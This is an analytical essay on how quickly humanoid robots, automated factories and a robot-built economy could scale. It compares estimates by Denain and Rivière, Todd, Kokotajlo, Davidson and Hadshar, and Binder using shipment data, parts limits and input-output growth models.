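Shorter lead times also let a manufacturer improve its product more often. In nine years, a firm with a 36-month cycle can bring out three generations, and one with a 22.5-month cycle almost five. If each generation performs 30 per cent better than the last, the slower firm's product improves about 2.2-fold and the faster firm's about 3.5-fold. Users of a robot or a medical device would get a good enough version years earlier. This assumes that the faster firm learns as much from each generation as the slower one does, which is doubtful if customers have used the last one for only a few months.

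Flexible factories reduce the risk of manufacturing a product that might not sell. Suppose a dedicated plant costs $100 million and becomes worthless if its product fails. A flexible plant costs $130 million, but if the product fails, its owner can recover 80 per cent of that by putting the plant to other uses. If the product has a 40 per cent chance of success, the dedicated plant has an expected loss of $60 million. The flexible plant has an expected loss of about $28 million, counting the $26 million lost if the product fails and the extra $30 million spent on the plant if it succeeds. If the chance of success is 90 per cent, the dedicated plant is the better choice, with an expected loss of $10 million against about $30 million.

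New technologies usually start out closer to the first case. Investors are more likely to fund a plant before demand is certain if they can reuse it, and small firms could rent time in it instead of building their own. Reuse could also reduce the carmakers' worry that Congress will stop buying drones after they have paid for the machinery. A factory that prints suspension parts for sports cars in peacetime keeps its machines running and its staff in practice. In a war, it could switch to missile frames as soon as it had the files, the powder and the buyer's approval.

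## How many robots could be built, and how soon

A robot that could do most manual work would create a larger demand shock than manufacturers have ever faced. Denain and Rivière suppose that humanoids reach this level within a few years, so orders surge and money is no constraint. They also suppose that human engineers, managers and workers still run the factories. They estimate future output first from past growth rates, then from the factory space, workers and parts needed to build the robots. They mostly leave out the effect of robots helping to build more robots, because it would become large only after many capable robots were at work.

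### Output in 2025 and 2026

Their estimates for 2025 cover five types. Quadrupeds are four-legged robots that mainly inspect and guard sites, and most wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners.

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–25 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 98 months |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months |
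| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |

Growth has since sped up for some of the mature types. IFR reported that industrial robot installations rose 11 per cent in 2025, a rate that would double them in about 80 months. Sales of consumer robots, most of them for housework, rose 37 per cent to almost 34.2 million, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Professional service robot shipments expand 24 per cent globally* (2026), which reprints an IFR release. At that rate they would double in 26 months. China made 635,056 industrial robots between January and July 2026, 28.5 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Global Times' *‘Robots building robots’*. That is more than IFR counted worldwide in all of 2025, so the Chinese statisticians evidently use a broader definition, and only their growth rate can usefully be compared with IFR's.

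Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots the industry ships. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) reports that the research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 worldwide in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts the total above 22,000. A Chinese industry alliance claims over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, cite another Chinese report with a higher count.

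The two research firms roughly agree on growth. Shipments rose almost fourfold in a year, so the six-month doubling time has held so far. Counterpoint Research expects shipments to exceed 50,000 for all of 2026, about three times the 2025 figure, which would mean a slightly longer doubling time of seven months.

Factory capacity is growing even faster than shipments. In September 2026 the Chinese company UBTECH opened a plant in Liuzhou that it says can make 10,000 humanoids a year, one every ten minutes. NDTV's *One Robot Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports the company's claim that it went from 1,000 units to 10,000 in under nine months, but the 10,000 figure is the plant's capacity. UBTECH delivered only about a thousand humanoids in the first half of the year and hopes to ship 5,000 of its main industrial series in 2026, according to Counterpoint Research. Exame's *Tudo o que se sabe sobre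 a fábrica chinesa* (2026) calculates that making 10,000 robots at ten minutes each takes only 1,667 hours, so the plant could exceed its rated output by running longer if it had the parts and the customers.

### Why the humanoid trend is a weak guide

If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, the world would have about 75 million humanoids by 2031. Denain and Rivière don't believe this projection, partly because fast growth is easy from such a small base and partly because of who is buying.

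More than 60 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, research and collecting training data, according to Counterpoint Research. Another 19 per cent went into services such as guiding visitors, 13 per cent into manufacturing and 5 per cent into logistics. Factories and warehouses therefore received only about 4,000 in six months. Smart Analytics Global, however, classed more than 70 per cent of shipments as industrial or commercial. The firms may define these categories differently, since a robot rented out for shows could count as either entertainment or commercial use.

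IFR used a stricter definition and counted only about 7,000 humanoids in 2025, all over 140 cm tall and intended for professional use. Its secretary general, Susanne Bieller, said that many of these did no productive work, because research institutions had bought them or companies were using them to generate data for AI models. Carmakers, among the first to try humanoids, had "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" in their plants, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*.

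A laboratory that needs 50 robots to collect data has little reason to buy 5,000. Such demand could level off long before output reached the millions, unless the data made the robots good enough for ordinary work. The trend is still some evidence that output could keep growing. Denain and Rivière point out that humanoid makers have barely begun to automate their production or organise their suppliers, so they have easy improvements left to make if demand grows.

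Quadrupeds are a better guide because customers already use them for inspection and security. Chinese makers have cut prices to more than 90 per cent below those of the American pioneer Boston Dynamics, and the cheapest models cost about $1,600.

Commercial forecasters expect humanoid growth to slow. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts just over 510,000 shipments in 2030, and Smart Analytics Global forecasts half a million. Bank of America forecasts 1.2 million, according to The Straits Times. None of these forecasts assumes that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work.

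### An estimate from past shocks

For their first estimate, Denain and Rivière compared the factor by which output grew each year before and after six demand shocks. In the cases they consider most comparable, that factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large, and they apply the same increase to robots. Quadruped output now grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year. A shock would raise that factor to between 3.2 and 5.1, so output would double every 5 to 7 months instead of every 10. Drone output would double every 8 to 14 months instead of every 33.

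For humanoids, they assume that growth slows to a doubling every nine months by the end of 2027, when output reaches 200,000 a year. Counterpoint Research's forecast supports that starting point, since 50,000 a year in the middle of 2026 becomes 200,000 after two nine-month doublings. A nine-month doubling time is an annual multiplier of 2.52. If a shock at the end of 2027 multiplies that by *r*, the yearly rate of output three years later is:

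$$200{,}000 \times (2.52\,r)^3 \approx 3.2\text{ million} \times r^3$$

Without a shock, *r* is 1 and output reaches 3.2 million a year by the end of 2030. With *r* between 1.4 and 2.2 it reaches 9 million to 34 million, which Denain and Rivière give as roughly 10 million to 30 million. Because the formula cubes *r*, the result depends heavily on which historical case one picks:

| Case | *r* | Humanoids a year at the end of 2030 |
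|---|---|---|
| World drone output after 2022 | 1.2 | 5 million |
| Soviet tanks | 1.4 | 10 million |
| American and European shells after 2022 | 1.7 | 16 million |
| American tanks | 1.7 | 17 million |
| American fighters | 2.2 | 36 million |
| American synthetic rubber | 4.7 | 320 million |

The range of 1.4 to 2.2 excludes the highest case, rubber, and the lowest, drones. Both omissions are defensible, because rubber output was so small and flat before the war that almost any growth afterwards would have produced a large ratio, and drone output rose much more steeply in Ukraine and Russia than in the world as a whole. But with all six cases, the range would be 5 million to 320 million robots, which is too wide to plan with.

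The method also assumes that a shock multiplies an industry's existing growth, which is doubtful for a product whose output already grows 2.5-fold a year. At the top of the range, humanoid output would have to multiply by 5.5 every year for three years, faster than any of the six industries grew after its shock. If humanoid output instead grew at the rates those industries reached, at the end of 2030 it would be about 1 million a year at the pace of shells since 2022, 4 million at the pace of wartime fighters, and 20 million at the pace of rubber.

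### An estimate from factories and parts

The second estimate is based on floor space. RoboFab, a factory of the American company Agility Robotics, has 70,000 square feet and makes perhaps 150 to 500 humanoids a year, with a target of 10,000. Car factories make about 0.1 cars per square foot a year. Denain and Rivière assume that RoboFab will reach 60 per cent of its target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot. At that density, 10 million humanoids a year would take 110 million square feet, which they equate to roughly 20 of Tesla's largest plants. As a rough check, the new UBTECH plant has 14,000 square metres, or 150,000 square feet, and would make 0.07 robots per square foot at its rated output. At that rate, 10 million robots a year would take about 150 million square feet.

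Denain and Rivière estimate that building these factories would take 40,000 workers and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000. The estimate for running them may be too low. If every plant employed as many people per square foot as RoboFab, which plans to employ 500, the workforce would be nearly 800,000. Larger factories should need fewer people per robot, but even 800,000 is less than 1 per cent of China's manufacturing workforce. Labour is therefore unlikely to limit output in China, though the United States would find it harder to recruit so many workers.

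Most parts are plentiful too. A million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1 per cent of the cameras the world makes. The world's servo motors would be enough for 4.5 million humanoids, its planetary roller screws (which turn a motor's rotation into a straight push) for 1.5 million, and its high-resolution encoders (which measure the angle of a joint) for 1.25 million. Precision reducers run out first:

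| Type of reducer | World output a year | Number per humanoid | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

Two types of reducer set the same limit, so doubling the supply of planetary reducers alone would not allow any more robots to be built. The actual limit today is below 500,000 because makers of industrial arms and other machines also buy reducers.

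Suppliers can raise this limit. Reducers must be accurate to a few thousandths of a millimetre, but making them doesn't require the dust-free rooms of a chip plant, and Chinese firms are already investing heavily and accepting low margins. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a shock, enough for 1.5 million to 3 million humanoids a year. With a shock, they consider an increase of 10 to 30 times plausible, enough for 5 million to 15 million. If output had already doubled when the shock came, it would have to multiply by 1.7 to 2.5 each year for three years to reach that range. This is ambitious, but American fighter production grew faster during the war.

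Building factories and expanding reducer production would both take time, so manufacturers would spend much of 2028 adding capacity. Denain and Rivière consider a rate of 1.5 million to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 clearly achievable, and 5 million to 10 million plausible. They think more than 15 million would take unusual luck and simple designs. These are rates at the end of 2030, so fewer would be made during that year. Their central estimate for quadrupeds, which need fewer precision parts, is 8 million to 15 million a year. For drones, they consider 100 million to 200 million a year achievable and 300 million to 500 million ambitious, with propellers the part most likely to run short.

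The estimate from parts deserves more weight than the one from past shocks, because anyone can check it against suppliers' plans. But it treats the world as a single market. More than 97 per cent of the humanoids shipped in early 2026 came from Chinese makers, according to WAM, and in July the American communications regulator barred imports of new humanoid models, Exame reports. If the two countries' supply chains separate, the United States would have to build its own reducer plants and assembly lines, and a world total of 5 million would be a poor guide to how many robots American factories could get.

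### What dexterous hands would do to the estimate

Denain and Rivière's reference robot has simple hands. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators (motor units that move a joint) in each hand, and Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot with such hands could need at least three times as many reducers as their reference robot. If reducers were still the limit, tripling the number per robot would cut the plausible range from 5–10 million robots to 1.7–3.3 million.

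If each of a robot's 100 hand actuators needed a strain wave reducer, the robot would use 112 reducers instead of 12, and today's reducer output would be enough for only 107,000 robots. Thirty times that output would be enough for 3.2 million. Finger reducers are also much smaller than the ones in arms and legs, so existing suppliers might not be able to make them on the same machines. But designers can avoid strain wave reducers in fingers by using cables or simpler gears, and a new type of reducer might be easy to mass-produce.

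Denain and Rivière doubt that robot hands will hold production back much. The most likely early jobs, in warehouses and light manufacturing, don't require full dexterity, and the robotics company Physical Intelligence has done precise tasks with simple grippers. This argument is good for the first million robots but weaker for the surge they set out to study, which depends on robots that can do most manual work, including wiring and repairs in cramped spaces. If only robots with complex hands can do those jobs, the robots that create unlimited demand will also be the hardest to make.

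### A billion robots from car factories

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, the writer Benjamin Todd gives a far higher estimate, that car factories could be making roughly a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kg each weigh as much as 1.7 billion robots of 80 kg. Todd assumes that the factories would be half as productive by weight when making robots. He calls this an order-of-magnitude estimate and says that it could take much longer if car factories turn out to be unsuitable. If output instead doubled every year from 10,000 robots, it would take 17 years to reach a billion a year.

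Todd's calculation implies that a car factory could make more than nine robots in place of each car. Denain and Rivière's floor-space figures imply slightly less than one. At their ratio, converting every car factory in the world would yield about 80 million robots a year. A humanoid robot weighs much less than a car, but it has dozens of powered joints that workers or machines must assemble, align and test. This work depends more on the number of parts than on their weight. If robots became as easy to assemble as household appliances, Todd's ratio might be closer to the truth.

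Parts are a bigger obstacle. A billion of Denain and Rivière's reference robots would need 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times current output. To reach that level in five years, suppliers would have to multiply output by about 4.6 every year, which is close to the wartime rate for synthetic rubber. If each robot carried a 2 kWh battery, a billion of them would also use the world's entire current battery output. Elon Musk has said that nearly all of Optimus's parts are new and have no supply chain, according to Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*. A converted car factory would keep its building and power supply but would still have to wait for those parts.

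One reader of Todd's article similarly objected that the change would take 20 years, because big car plants depend on whole regions of suppliers and complex robots need careful calibration. Test times at the UBTECH plant partly address the calibration concern. Each robot there is tested for more than four hours, so a plant that finishes one every ten minutes needs only about 25 test stations. To make a billion robots a year, the industry would need around 460,000 stations running day and night, which is a lot but not obviously impossible to build.

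Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI development, replied to Todd by recalling that combat aircraft output in the Second World War grew about tenfold in one to two years and then roughly doubled each year. From this he guessed that if everyone thought humanoids were the key to victory, humanoid output could grow tenfold a year, from 10,000 to a billion in five years. But the aircraft record doesn't support five years at that pace. Two years of tenfold growth followed by three doublings would turn 10,000 robots into 8 million. At the wartime growth rate of American fighter output, 2.8-fold a year, even the first tenfold rise would take more than two years. Todd answered that ten times a year for five years sounded like a lot.

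Todd and Kokotajlo both expect much faster growth if AI far more capable than people directs the work. Todd guesses that the build-up could then be two to ten times faster than historical ones, and Kokotajlo that production could reach a billion robots a year within about a year. Denain and Rivière exclude this case, which partly explains why their numbers differ from Kokotajlo's. If people manage the work, the disagreement is mainly about how many robots a production line could make in place of each car and how quickly suppliers can make new kinds of parts. The available evidence favours Denain and Rivière on both questions.

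### Whether buyers would want them

All of these estimates assume that nearly anyone would buy a robot if they could get one. Todd supports this by calculating running costs, starting from a robot price of about $100,000. He assumes that cost falls 20 per cent with each doubling of output, so a thousandfold increase in output would cut the price to about $10,000. A $10,000 robot that worked around the clock for three years would cost about $0.40 an hour, to which he adds about the same again for maintenance and $0.03 for electricity. The AI might at first cost as much as $10 an hour, but he expects that to become negligible within six years.

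Robots also typically take three to ten times as long as people to do a task, according to an Epoch AI review of robot capabilities. The review found that developers rarely show robots coping with new tasks without extensive retraining. Working longer hours makes up for some of the slowness. A robot that takes five times as long as a person does four hours of human work in 20 hours.

At that speed, the hardware and maintenance for a $100,000 robot cost about $38 per hour of human work, and Todd's early AI costs would add another $50. For a $10,000 robot with cheap AI, the total is about $4. Todd bases his maintenance allowance on cars, which are parked most of the day, so it may be far too low for a robot that runs continuously. But even if annual repairs cost twice the robot's price, work by the cheaper robot would cost only about $13 an hour. Slow robots could therefore sell very well once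 they are cheap and reliable, but today's prices are hard to justify for most jobs.

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) doubts that humanoids are close to this point. Most current uses are specialised and often rely on teleoperation, or remote control by a person, according to Vietnam Investment Review. An operator who steers one slow robot all day saves no labour, though one who steps in only occasionally could look after many. IFR also lists unfinished safety standards, high training and maintenance costs, and the lack of a strong business case, especially in industry. Its *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* explains that humanoids in factories compete with conventional machines as well as people, and have to match those machines on cycle time, energy use and durability. Safety is a particular problem for two-legged robots because they fall over when they lose power, possibly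 onto someone, whereas an industrial arm can simply stop when something goes wrong.

Better AI could remove the need for teleoperation and speed up the work, but it would help less with worn gears or falls. Lowering the price is harder still, because it falls mainly as output grows, and few firms will buy thousands of robots at a loss to make them cheaper for everyone else. A government under strategic pressure might. In Todd's model, 100,000 robots at an average of $50,000 would cost $5 billion, less than the Pentagon's largest missile contracts of 2026, and the order would give reducer makers a reason to expand before private demand arrived. If the robots still couldn't do useful work, the government would own 100,000 expensive machines and suppliers would have built plants for demand that never came.

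## Growth when robots build robots and factories

A government that bought 100,000 robots today would still need people to build the next 100,000. If robots could build robots and factories, mine the ore and run the power stations, industry could grow without waiting for more workers. Several researchers have calculated that it might then double about once a year. No one has seen an economy do this, and the calculations use data on present-day industry but assume full automation.

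### Why the workforce limits growth

A workshop with ten lathes and ten machinists gains little from ten more lathes. Economists often describe a whole economy in a similar way:

$$Y = K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

*Y* is output, *K* is capital (machines, buildings and other equipment), *L* is labour, and *α* measures how much capital contributes to output, usually about a third. Doubling capital while the workforce stays the same raises output by only 26 per cent (a factor of 2<sup>1/3</sup>). The next doubling adds another 26 per cent, but the cost of replacing worn-out machines doubles each time and eventually takes up all the investment. Binder points out that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces old capital.

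If machines can do the work, factories can add labour by building more machines. Doubling the stock of machines, including robots, then doubles output, and growth no longer slows as the economy gets bigger, at least until another input runs short.

This argument does not depend on new inventions. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* reviews a stronger version, in which a larger economy also produces more ideas. Doubling every input then more than doubles output, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Epoch's researchers caution that bottlenecks other than labour may also limit today's growth rate.

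### From directed workers to robot factories

In a Forethought note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar divide the automation of production into three stages. At first, people do the physical work while AI directs them. Robots then replace the people, until factories can run and build more factories without them. In the last stage, tiny machines (nanotechnology) build almost anything. They expect AI to automate office work before physical work because it can learn office work from existing documents, while data on physical tasks is expensive to collect.

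In a forum summary of the note, Forethought's researchers suggest that the roughly tenfold gain from AI-directed workers could come within a few years. The figure is based mainly on current differences in productivity between workers and between firms. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm.

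The factor of three looks much too high for manufacturing. In later work, Binder used American data in which a plant at the 90th percentile gets roughly 50 per cent more output than the average plant from the same inputs. He attributed only about a third of the spread between plants to things AI could plausibly fix, such as management and the use of information technology, and the rest to location, pricing and measurement error. Closing that third would raise output by about 15 per cent. The two estimates don't measure quite the same thing, because output per worker varies more than output per unit of all inputs, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

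For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar make two rough estimates of how quickly robots and their factories could double. One asks how long today's factories would take to produce equipment worth as much as themselves. The note prints this ratio upside down, as output divided by capital, although its worked examples use it correctly:

$$\text{payback time} = \frac{\text{value of capital}}{\text{yearly output}}$$

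American manufacturing had $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value, so the payback time is about two years. If nothing wears out and each new machine starts work at once, growth compounds and the capital doubles in about 1.4 years (ln 2 times the payback time). If 7 per cent of the capital wore out every year, doubling would take 1.7 years.

These figures exclude the cost of labour, which Davidson and Hadshar put at very roughly half the cost of making physical capital. They expect robots to be cheaper than people, and round-the-clock operation to more than offset the remaining labour cost. They also guess that skilled direction by AI could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, and conclude that it would be about a year or less.

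They also estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, twice as productively as the average worker, would do about $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

But the factory cost in that price is only the rent on existing space, and a doubling robot population would need new factories. If owners normally recover the cost of a factory over ten years, a two-year doubling time would force them to recover it in two, making the factory cost per robot five times as high. In the extreme case where the whole $100,000 was factory cost, it would rise to $500,000, about what the robot would earn in two years. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen their estimate of the doubling time to one or two years. They then shorten it to about a year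 or less because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's cost.

They give this estimate less weight than the one from factory capital, which seems right because a wage measures how much a robot would save its owner today, and wages for this kind of work would fall as robots became common. But the estimate from factory capital leaves out the industries that supply manufacturers with ore, electricity and buildings, which would also have to double.

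### Input-output tables and the maximum growth rate

Input-output tables record those purchases. Leontief, who developed the tables, used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and according to Binder he came within a couple of percentage points. Combined with data on how much equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out, the tables give the maximum growth rate, which is the fastest a fully automated economy can expand if it reinvests all its output.

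A very small economy shows how this works. It has steelworks and machine factories, and both use the same kind of machine. One machine in a steelworks makes 20 tonnes of steel a year. One machine in a machine factory makes one new machine a year, from 10 tonnes of steel. If the economy makes *S* tonnes of steel and *M* new machines a year, and owns *K* machines, then:

$$S = 10M \qquad K = \frac{S}{20} + M \qquad g = \frac{M}{K} = \frac{1}{\frac{10}{20} + 1} \approx 0.67$$

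With 150 machines, the best split is 50 in the steelworks and 100 in the machine factories. The steelworks make 1,000 tonnes of steel a year, exactly enough for 100 new machines. If new machines start work immediately, the stock doubles in about 12.5 months. If a tenth of the machines wear out every year, 15 of the 100 new ones replace them, the growth rate falls to 0.57 a year, and doubling takes about 15 months.

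The economy grows more slowly with any other split. With 100 machines in the steelworks and 50 in the machine factories, it makes twice as much steel but only half as many machines, and three-quarters of the steel goes to waste. A real economy that automated tomorrow would start out similarly unbalanced.

With hundreds of industries, the calculation has the same structure:

$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx$$

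Here *x* lists the yearly output of every industry. *Ax* is what the industries use up, such as steel and electricity, *Dx* replaces worn-out equipment, and *gBx* is new equipment for growth. *B* is the amount of equipment each industry needs per unit of yearly output, and *g* is the growth rate. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the largest *g* at which all industries can grow together.

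### Binder's results

Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, solved this equation for 398 American industries in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used production methods from 2017 and added one industry that makes robots and another that runs data centres. His growth rates compound continuously, so a rate of 0.56 a year means growth by a factor of 1.75 each year.

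| Assumptions, added one after another | Rate at current use of equipment | Rate at emergency use | Doubling time at emergency use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computers cost money | 0.56 | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining needs twice as much capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 12 months |
| New capital takes time to build | 0.45 | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 26 months |

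Emergency use means that every plant has staff around the clock, with normal stops for maintenance. Robots could do maintenance and change tools faster than people, so an automated economy might well exceed this level of use. Binder calculates that running every machine for all 168 hours of the week would raise the rate to 1.26, before accounting for delays and mining costs.

In an economy growing this fast, machinery would make up 17 per cent of output, compared with 1 per cent today, and construction almost 20 per cent, compared with 5. Robots would account for only 1.4 per cent and data centres for 0.5 per cent.

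Those shares are small because Binder's robot is cheap. It costs $30,000 and works all the time at human speed, so it replaces about four full-time workers. A $100,000 robot that took five times as long as a person would cost about 17 times as much for the same amount of work. In the series, ten times costlier robots and ten times the computing reduce the growth rate at current use of equipment from 0.56 to 0.33, which lengthens the doubling time from 15 months to 25. Growth would still be very fast, but the slowdown is larger than Binder suggests in his essay for AI Frontiers, where he writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly.

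Data from other rich countries give similar rates, so the result doesn't depend on quirks in American statistics. But it assumes that industries will keep needing inputs in the same proportions while machinery's share of output grows sixteenfold. Leontief's steel forecast supports the method, but the American economy changed much less between 1945 and 1950 than today's economy would in becoming a robot economy.

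### Delays, depletion and electricity

Construction time slows a fast-growing economy far more than a slow-growing one, because an unfinished factory makes no machines while the rest of the economy doubles. At emergency use, a six-month delay for buildings lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.68, and a two-year delay lowers it to 0.49. These delays are about half the actual construction time, since builders install the last materials just before the factory opens.

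Binder thinks robot crews could build a factory in three to six months. He mistakes Tesla's 168 working days in Shanghai for calendar days, but a few extra weeks make little difference to his result. A more important problem is that no one has built whole power grids, mines and chip plants at close to that pace.

Ore depletion would slow growth only slightly. After several doublings of the economy, copper mines would need two to three times as much capital per tonne and iron mines about 1.5 times as much, which together would lower the growth rate by about 0.02. Manufacturers could also replace some copper with aluminium, which is abundant.

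Oil is scarcer, and Binder's series estimates that building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. If oil and gas needed five times as much capital, the rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.58. Coal would last far longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

Electrification avoids this but lowers the growth rate. The rate is 0.50 with nuclear power at the costs Binder projects for 2030, and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. Binder later agreed with a reader that four hours of storage isn't enough for a reliable supply, so the solar figure is too high unless batteries become very cheap.

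The table of results accounts for the change of energy source only by doubling the capital that mining needs, which lowers the rate to 0.70. His own figures for an electrified economy are much lower, even before construction time is included. If construction delays reduced those figures about as much as they reduce the rates in the table, the rate would be roughly 0.40 to 0.44 and the economy would double every 19 to 21 months. A one-year doubling time therefore assumes either that the economy keeps burning fossil fuels or that clean electricity becomes much cheaper to build.

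### Why the first doubling takes longest

The maximum growth rate applies only once an economy has the right mix of industries. At the start it has almost no automated factories, so ordinary industry has to build the first ones. Suppose the existing economy has a constant yearly output *Y* and puts a share *i* of it into a new automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. The automated sector's capital *K* then grows in two ways, from its own output and from outside investment:

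$$\frac{dK}{dt} = gK + iY$$

If *K* starts at zero, the solution is:

$$K(t) = \frac{iY}{g}\left(e^{gt} - 1\right)$$

Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the old economy. If each unit of yearly output requires *v* units of capital, that happens when *K* = *vY*. Solving for the time gives:

$$T = \frac{1}{g}\ln\left(1 + \frac{gv}{i}\right)$$

The table shows the result in years when capital is worth three years' output, which is roughly true of the United States.

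| Share of output invested | *g* = 0.4 | *g* = 0.6 | *g* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 5.8 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| 1% | 12.0 | 8.7 | 6.9 |
| 0.1% | 17.7 | 12.5 | 9.7 |

An investment rate of 13 per cent is about what Americans now put into buildings and equipment. With *g* at 0.6, the first doubling takes 4.5 years, even though a mature automated economy would double in 14 months. The next doubling takes about 21 months and the one after that 17.

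Investment has a surprisingly weak effect on the time to the first doubling because it appears inside a logarithm. A private group that could raise only a thousandth of national output would reach the first doubling in 12.5 years. A government that treated automation as a war effort and invested 40 per cent would reach it in 2.8 years instead of 4.5. But the formula assumes that any kind of output can be turned into robots and factories, and a large part of national output consists of services, such as restaurant meals and insurance, that can't be.

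### The model with separate industries

Binder therefore modelled the transition with 71 industries, each limited by its own equipment. In the model, a planner decides what to build but must let people consume at least as much of everything as they do now. Machinery and metal output double within months because they start from a small base. Energy grows the slowest of the important industries because it is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. Energy output is also a fair measure of the economy's size, because every other industry uses energy.

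In this model, energy output doubles in about four years and doubles again in another two, Binder reports. The times depend on how much the economy invests and how long new capital takes to become useful. With equipment in emergency use, the results in years are:

| Largest share of output invested | Delay before new capital works | First doubling of energy | Fourfold energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 2.4 | 3.8 |
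| 100% | 6 months | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 6 months | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 12 months | 5.8 | 8.4 |
| 30% | 6 months | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| 30% | 12 months | 6.7 | more than 10 |

Raising the limit on investment from 50 to 100 per cent brings the first doubling forward by only about two months, because there aren't enough machine-tool makers and metalworks to turn the extra money into equipment. Above about 70 per cent, a higher limit makes no difference to the first doubling. Cutting the construction delay from a year to six months saves 18 months. Once investment was already high, strategic pressure would therefore help much more by speeding up construction than by making people consume less.

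Converting existing buildings and machinery would also save little time, at most a few months. Detroit's car plants were well suited to making tanks, but most of the surplus capital in today's economy is housing, shops and offices, and people still use most of it.

The early years might look like an ordinary boom. Investors would bid against each other for machine tools and builders, so Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, and more people might take factory jobs while the boom lasted. In his model, the number of robots passes 20 million after about four years. Denain and Rivière's estimates of robot output before full automation are compatible with that.

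The model starts with AI and robots that can already do every task, in an economy that hasn't prepared for them. In reality, companies would have built many automated factories before every task could be automated, which would shorten the transition. But they would also need time to learn how to build such factories, which would lengthen it.

### How much people would invest

Binder calculates that if a machine economy reinvested half its output and the other half went to people, its output would double every 20 months. The supply of goods and services for people to consume would double at the same rate.

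Economists usually model this choice as a trade-off between consuming now and consuming more later. People consume more now if they dislike waiting more, or if they place less value on extra goods once they are rich. In Binder's table of results, this choice alone lengthens the doubling time from 14 months to 26. He doubts that such models can predict behaviour in such an unusual economy. In Forethought's interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, he argues that competition would make it hard to sustain high consumption at the expense of growth. A firm or country that consumed half its output would soon be much smaller than one that consumed nothing. Rival states might react strongly to that gap, but a company's shareholders might prefer to take the money.

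### Better methods

All these figures are calculated with production methods fixed as they were in 2017, when labour was expensive and factories had to accommodate people. In a later part of the series, Binder asked how much faster an automated economy could grow with methods that already exist or once existed. His central range is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

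The safest gain comes from leaving out what only human workers need, such as offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. With fast construction, this raises the growth rate from about 0.68 to 0.88. It also makes more sense to build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, it grows about a billionfold over the 30-year life of a machine, so the machine is a negligible part of the capital stock for nearly all of that time.

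Older production methods could help for a similar reason. For decades manufacturers replaced workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed to make each tonne of steel. If robots make labour cheap, a steel mill built to a 1947 design may be a better investment than a modern one. Binder let his model choose among the methods used in the US in five different years between 1947 and 2017, for the 97 industries he could compare. Together with the other changes, this raised the rate to between 1.69 and 1.84.

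The upper figures are much less certain than those for 2017. Binder says his estimates of how far engineers could cut the cost of each type of equipment came from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and are not based on measurements. He also has to assume that manufacturers could revive methods nobody has used for generations, and that robots could do the work as cheaply as in his central case.

### Learning from each doubling

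Growth would accelerate if machines became cheaper as factories made more of them. In a simple model, halving the cost of robots and factories doubles their growth rate, because the same output buys twice as many. Davidson and Hadshar looked up how many doublings of production it takes to halve costs, and found about three for the economy as a whole, one to ten for chemicals and energy, and only 0.2 for computer chips, which are an exception. For robots, they guess between one and five.

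If the growth rate doubles after every *k* doublings of the stock, each doubling takes 2<sup>−1/*k*</sup> times as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of one year, a thousandfold increase takes:

| Doublings of the stock needed to halve cost | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| no learning | 10 years |
| 5 | 5.8 years |
| 3 | 4.4 years |
| 1 | 2.0 years |

Taken literally, this model produces infinite growth in a finite time, so it must break down at some point. Construction time is one reason. Suppose an economy's capital could grow at a rate *a* if new capital worked immediately, but it takes *L* years to install. Today's new capital then comes from output *L* years ago, and the growth rate satisfies:

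$$g = a\,e^{-gL}$$

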